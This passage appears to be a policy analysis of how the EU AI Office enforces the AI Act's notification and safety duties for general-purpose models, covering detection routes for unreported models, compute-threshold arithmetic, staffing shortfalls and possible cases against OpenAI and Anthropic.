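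Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. It can close a case by decision if it sees no grounds for a fine, and reopen it if the provider's information turns out to be incomplete or misleading.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them, since both happened during testing. Nobody has reported that the investigations concern notification, but it could become relevant. To fine OpenAI under Article 55 for its handling of the unreleased research model, the Commission would have to show that the model was in the systemic-risk class. If it was, OpenAI should presumably have notified the Commission, unless an earlier notification for the same pre-training run already covered the model.

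### How the Office could find an unreported model

The Office's tools work best on models that are already on the market.

| Route | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public compute estimates | Anyone, including the Office | Often wrong by a factor of two or more, and of little help with secret models |
| Qualified alert | Scientific panel | The experts may know little more than the public does |
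| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with providers | Someone has to know both the compute and the law, and take the risk |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on a model | They rarely know how much compute the developer used |
| Request for information | Commission | It has to know which company to ask |

The AI Office opened its reporting channels around the time its powers began. The European Commission also launched a Complaint Tool for the general public, but describes it as a way to report providers of AI *systems* that the Office supervises. A researcher who suspects that a company has hidden a large model is neither an insider nor a downstream provider, so apparently has no dedicated channel. They could still write to the Office or try to interest a member of the panel.

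The Commission promises to treat reports through these channels confidentially. But under the implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings agrees that the accused provider may get access to them, subject to the protections for confidential information. A small company might therefore hesitate to complain about the developer whose model it depends on. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances if disclosure would do too much harm.

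Compute estimates and reports mainly help the Commission decide whom to question. To prove that a model crossed the threshold, the Commission needs the provider's records or enough facts to do the calculation itself. For example, if a model's public summary puts its training text in the top band and its weights show a dense design with more than about 167 billion parameters, the model must have crossed the threshold, so the Commission would not need the provider's own estimate. The same method would fail for a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does. It would need about 45 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the summary does not show whether the developer used 11 trillion or 50 trillion, so the Commission would have to request the exact number.

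A request is also the best way to expose a provider that has failed to notify, because the provider must either disclose the compute or give a false answer, which is a separate ground for a fine under Article 101. The published accounts of the August requests don't mention a question about compute. The Office may still have asked one, since Mätzler concludes from the requests that the Office expects providers to have checked the systemic-risk criteria.

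The Commission does not appear to have designated any model, although it has had the power to do so since August 2025. However, a decision addressed to one company could have stayed confidential. During the first year, the Commission would have had to base any designation on public information and whatever the provider chose to share.

### Self-declaration and the size of the Office

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued in a November open letter that the Office depends too heavily on what companies tell it. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the letter, which also calls on the Commission to follow up its requests with every further step the Act allows, up to fines and removal from the market.

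In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers also set many of the standards by which the Office judges them. She gives the example of OpenAI, which counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes when it tested the model for dangerous capabilities. This was cautious because it overestimates what the model can do, but OpenAI was free to choose otherwise. Lena proposes that the Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which developers make such choices.

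This criticism applies less to notification than to the safety duties. The Commission has defined what counts towards 10^25 FLOP and how accurate the estimate must be, so two providers with the same records should reach similar totals, except in unclear cases such as reinforcement learning. The difficulty with notification is that the records belong to the provider.

The other complaint is that the Office has too few staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The New York Times found staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and Christoph cites this figure when he calls the Office "significantly underresourced". The roughly 40 people in the AI safety unit have to read safety frameworks, model reports and the answers to the August requests while preparing possible cases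 against two of the world's best-funded AI companies. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

Virkkunen says the existing rules are perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Commission also has the panel's 60 experts and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who became the Office's lead scientific adviser in 2026. The panel has already helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, but its members are advisers and do not replace permanent staff who can audit a training log.

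The criticism that the AI Office was slow is only partly fair. The Office sent its first requests 22 days after it gained the power to do so. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first case against a large platform, X, within months of the rules taking effect, and its early cases produced no fines in the first year. If the Office opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved at about the same speed. Preparation was slower, especially the appointment of the panel.

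The AI Office has to rely on self-declaration when a company notifies it, because only the company knows what it plans to train. This is much easier to justify if companies expect the Office to check some declarations later, but the Office has given no public sign that it checks any. It could start without many more staff by asking each recipient of the August requests for the compute of its largest training run since August 2025, with supporting records, and comparing the answers with the notifications on file.
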